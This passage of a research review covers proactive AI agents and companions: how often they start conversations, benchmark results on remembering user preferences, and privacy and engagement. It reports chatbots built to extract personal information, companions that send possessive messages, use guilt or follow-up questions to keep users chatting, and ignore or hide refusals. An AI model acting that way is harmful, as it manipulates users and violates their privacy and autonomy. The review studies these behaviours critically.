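- The "active contributor" had a threshold of 3.59 and posted a quick remark 20% of the time when nothing passed.
- The "selective participant" had a threshold of 4.09 and otherwise stayed silent.

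Six people liked the active contributor best, four preferred the non-stop chatter and two preferred the selective participant, which seven people rated the worst. People complained that the selective participant seemed uninterested unless somebody addressed it, and that the non-stop chatter spoke over people or changed the subject.

This is weak evidence that a moderate amount of initiative works best. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as six, four and two would happen about 42% of the time. People's ratings of the three versions mostly did not differ significantly. The setting also favoured talkative agents, because a casual chat has no task that a quiet agent could help with. In a work meeting, the selective participant might have come first.

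Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, used the same approach in Lita, a companion that nine of their colleagues used on Slack for about a month. Lita produced 57,038 possible thoughts and posted only 441 unprompted, partly because each thought had to pass a separate check with instructions to block it when in doubt. People answered 22.4% of the unprompted messages within an hour, compared with 72.6% of Lita's replies to them. Much of this gap is expected because someone who has just written to Lita is already at the keyboard. Asked to describe the relationship, one participant called Lita a passer-by and another a drifting ghost. Nobody used a version that only replied, so the study can't show whether the unprompted messages made people like Lita more or less.

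How an agent starts a conversation may matter as much as how often it does so. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that comments on what a person is browsing. It waits until they have scrolled past about 20 items, makes an observation such as "Your feed is 70% food", and offers choices. It changes nothing until the person clicks. People rated this initiative 5.61 out of 7 for acceptability and did not report significantly less control than with a chatbot that waited for them to start. But in an earlier design study, two people said a more proactive version felt like "someone looking over my shoulder".

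### Remembering what people want

Since people differ in how much initiative they like, an agent should learn what each user prefers. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, MemPABench, to test this. Four simulated users, based on renamed television characters, each work with an assistant for 99 sessions over four months. They have 14 kinds of preference about interaction, including how often the assistant should make contact, when it should act without approval and how it should ask for missing information. Each preference is set separately for work and personal life, and about a third differ between the two.

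The users never name their preferences and only react to what the assistant does, for example by objecting to a reminder. The assistant later has to choose the right setting in a new situation. These are the averages for four language models:

| What the assistant could use | Correct settings |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Three systems that search past conversations or notes | 49.9–50.0% |
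| A file of notes that it reads in full | 59.2% |
| The correct setting, given directly | 99.0% |

In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder at work. All four memory systems stored the objection, but only the file supplied it to the assistant at the next decision. With the other three, the assistant again chose a high level of outreach, which to the user would look as if it had ignored the objection.

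Assistants with the file tend to carry a preference over from the user's work to their personal life, or the reverse. Where the work and personal settings differed, they got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without memory. The file did help them follow changes. They had the right setting both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% without memory.

Some users wanted the assistant to gather missing information in a particular way, such as step by step. Even when assistants chose the correct setting, they often asked too little and guessed the rest. They again answered by default, although these users would have welcomed a question.

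MemPABench involved no real users, so it measures how well an assistant follows preferences, but not how much people mind when it fails to. It also covers what happens after a complaint, which few other tests do.

Some existing companions handle refusals in ways that users can't easily see. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines the code of several such systems. In N.E.K.O., declining a mini-game only delays the next invitation. Miru writes the user's responses to earlier messages into its record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that shows this record to the user. A person who ignores a message because they are busy can't check whether Miru has recorded a lack of interest. N.E.K.O. also stops making contact for a while after the user says goodbye, and another system, Sentient, holds back notifications during quiet hours.

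A researcher could measure whether an agent respects a refusal by counting how often it repeats a kind of contact after the user has turned it down. A proactive response rate would not show this.

### Questions and personal information

Users' answers to an agent's questions sometimes reveal personal information. The answer to "Which Cambridge?" reveals little, but the answer to a question about why the user is travelling might reveal an illness or a divorce.

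The setting affects how much people disclose. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people revealed personal data in more than 35% of turns when they used ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18–20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT's questions caused the disclosures, because people who want company may start by talking about themselves.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports that chatbots built to extract personal details got people to reveal them, although participants were free to refuse. For comparison, the researchers gave other people a form that asked for similar details and promised a more personal experience in return. A form shows all its questions at once, so people can see how much they are being asked to reveal before they answer. In a conversation, each question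 may seem harmless and follow naturally from the last. As with the customer-service chatbot that probed for its company, the user may not know who benefits.

An agent that asks only when the answer could change what it does will also collect less personal information. Researchers could report the share of personal questions whose answers the agent used. But a system that personalises everything could use almost any detail, so measures of the burden of asking should also include the loss of privacy, as in the method that weighs a preference's value for future tasks.

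### Questions that keep people talking

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions on services including Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Participants said their companions ended each turn with a follow-up question. One man had felt down, talked about it and said he felt better. The conversation could naturally have stopped there, but his companion asked him to say more, and whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief".

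Unprompted messages could be more intrusive. One woman's AI companion sent her notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking where she was and why she was with a person instead. Another woman suspected that her companion's messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but still felt that the companion might need her company.

Some participants valued this initiative. One said that when her companion brought up a small detail from days earlier, she felt he had really remembered it. The same behaviour showed no link with satisfaction in MemUse, but she was in a relationship with her companion, while Luke's users were paid to keep a diary.

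These interviews show that such behaviour happens and how it can feel. They don't show how common it is, because Chen and Hiniker chose people who had been in romantic relationships with AI and contacted some who had already posted about their experiences. The interviews also can't show whether a company designed a particular question to prolong use, because a model that has learned to sound caring might generate the same question without any such design.

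SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) describes a case in which keeping users was a stated aim. Meta was building chatbots that would follow up on earlier conversations on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*, Meta confirmed that it was testing such messages. It said that a chatbot would write only within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had asked at least five questions, and would not write again if the first message got no reply. Treating silence as a refusal is a sensible limit, and stricter than N.E.K.O.'s longer wait between invitations.

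It is less clear that initiative keeps people using a chatbot. The study of role-playing chatbots found no such link, but it counted all kinds of initiative together, from questions that helped the user to questions that only invited another reply.

Conversation length is therefore a poor measure of whether people welcome an agent's initiative, and a worse one when simulated users carry on regardless. Someone may stay because the next question is interesting, or because leaving feels unkind. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) uses a better design. Its experiment shows users manipulative messages when they try to leave, and tests whether curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment explains any extra time they spend. Researchers could test ordinary follow-up questions in the same way, by recording whether the user had already tried to end the conversation and asking later whether they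 were glad they stayed.
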